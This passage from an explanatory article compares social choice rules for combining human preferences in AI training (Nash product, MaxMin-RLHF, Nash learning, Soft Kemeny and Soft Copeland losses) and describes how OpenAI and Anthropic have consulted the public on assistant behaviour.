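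Research on citizens' assemblies separates entropy from fairness more explicitly. To choose the members of an assembly by lot, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, maximise the entropy of the distribution over possible panels. They also let the organisers constrain each person's probability of selection, and maximising entropy then spreads the probability over the possible panels as evenly as those constraints allow. In maximum-entropy voting, the corresponding constraints are pairwise vote shares. Using them already gives every voter equal weight and discards the strength of their preferences, and maximising entropy afterwards can't reverse either choice.

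### Other rules for combining preferences

In other rules, the treatment of disagreement is more explicit. The table shows four of them applied to the spreadsheet users, with the equally spaced utilities above, equal weight for each user and no KL penalty. E_π is the average under policy π.

| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | Σ w_i E_π[u_i] | Always B |
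| Nash product | Σ w_i log E_π[u_i] | A 20%, B 80% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The lowest E_π[r_g] of any group g | A 33%, B 67% |
| Nash learning | The lowest chance that π beats any rival policy | Always A |

Mean utility makes the fullest use of information about how strongly people feel, but it requires that information on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Maximizing mean utility can also impose a large loss on a few people in exchange for small gains to many.

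The Nash product, from bargaining theory, partly solves the problem of scale. Doubling a user's utilities adds the same constant to every policy's total log utility, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The result still depends on each user's zero point, the outcome that counts as worthless for them. Someone has to choose that outcome, and a policy that gave any user only that outcome would score minus infinity.

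MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a reward model for each group and trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the example, both groups end up with a utility of 2/3. The rule protects small groups but ignores their size, so the policy would be the same if the smaller group made up only 1% of users. The result also depends on how the developer divides users into groups, and the rule requires comparing rewards across groups. If one group rated everything lower out of habit, the policy would serve that group alone.

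Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces a reply, and a policy's score is the share of users who prefer its reply. The best policy is one that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Voting theorists have studied the same solution since the 1960s under the name *maximal lottery*. Finding it requires no utilities, and if one reply beats each of the others by majority vote, the best policy always gives that reply.

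When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomizes among the replies. If 60% of users prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the policy sends A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. Each reply's probability is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. Near-duplicates of a reply split its probability and leave the other replies' probabilities unchanged, so copying a reply doesn't raise its chances.

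Gölz and colleagues' guarantee of the lowest possible distortion is a good reason to use Nash learning when a developer has only comparisons, though it depends on people making Bradley–Terry errors. But Nash learning serves minorities poorly. In the example, the 40% of users who rank A last always receive it, and they would even if the majority barely preferred A to B.

### Changing the loss function

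All these rules change what the policy maximises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead keeps the usual reward model, which gives each reply one score, and changes the *loss*, the quantity that fitting minimises. An earlier review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences.

Let Δ be the first reply's lead in score, and let y be +1 if a person prefers the first reply and −1 if they prefer the second. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting minimises the sum of log(1 + e^−yΔ). The *Soft Kemeny* loss is

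σ(−yΔ/τ)

where σ is again the logistic function and τ is now a smoothing parameter. When τ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the answer and close to 1 if they contradict it. Minimising the total therefore finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which is the voting rule of John Kemeny. For the spreadsheet users, the ranking ABC contradicts 40% of answers on each of two pairs, a total of 0.8. The totals for BAC and BCA are 1.0 and 1.2, so A comes first.

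The *Soft Copeland* loss is meant to rank replies by Copeland score, which counts majority wins whatever their margin:

−y × s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2))

Here β controls how sharply s levels off, and the term with λ keeps the scores finite. An and colleagues prove that the best gap for a single pair has the same direction as the majority. But a reward model has to fit all the pairs with the same scores, and the proof doesn't cover that. If η is the share of users who prefer the first reply, the average loss for a pair is

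−(2η − 1) × s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²

The majority's margin, 2η − 1, multiplies the first term, so large majorities count for more than small ones. A large λ keeps the gaps small. In that range s is nearly a straight line, so the best scores are proportional to each reply's total margin. If every pair appears equally often, these scores give the Borda ranking. A small λ lets the gaps grow until s levels off, and the loss then penalises contradicted answers much as Soft Kemeny does. For the spreadsheet users with τ and β both equal to 1, B comes first when λ is above about 0.047 and A when it is below, so the choice of λ can decide whether the majority gets its favourite.

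An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic comparisons of five, seven or nine options, giving each option its own score. The Bradley–Terry loss often failed to choose the Condorcet winner when the comparisons came from several kinds of user. Soft Kemeny always chose it, and Soft Copeland did so when the majorities were stable. These results support the claim that the loss affects whose preferences prevail, but the tests involved no language models or human feedback. Under the usual definitions, the paper's summary table is also wrong to list Kemeny's rule as always choosing a Condorcet winner but not always choosing an option that a majority ranks first, because any such option is a Condorcet winner.

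### What AI companies do

Companies have consulted the public about how their assistants should behave, but mostly to inform written principles. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged replies to prompts about contested values. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two largely agreed. It adopted some changes where they differed and declined or postponed others. OpenAI's staff chose the survey questions and decided which disagreements should lead to changes.

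Anthropic had tried a more formal procedure in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an assistant, and the researchers trained a model on a list drawn from the results. They favoured principles that had support across groups of participants with different opinions. This keeps smaller groups from being outvoted, but it also leaves out principles on which the groups disagree, so somebody else has to decide what the assistant does on those questions.
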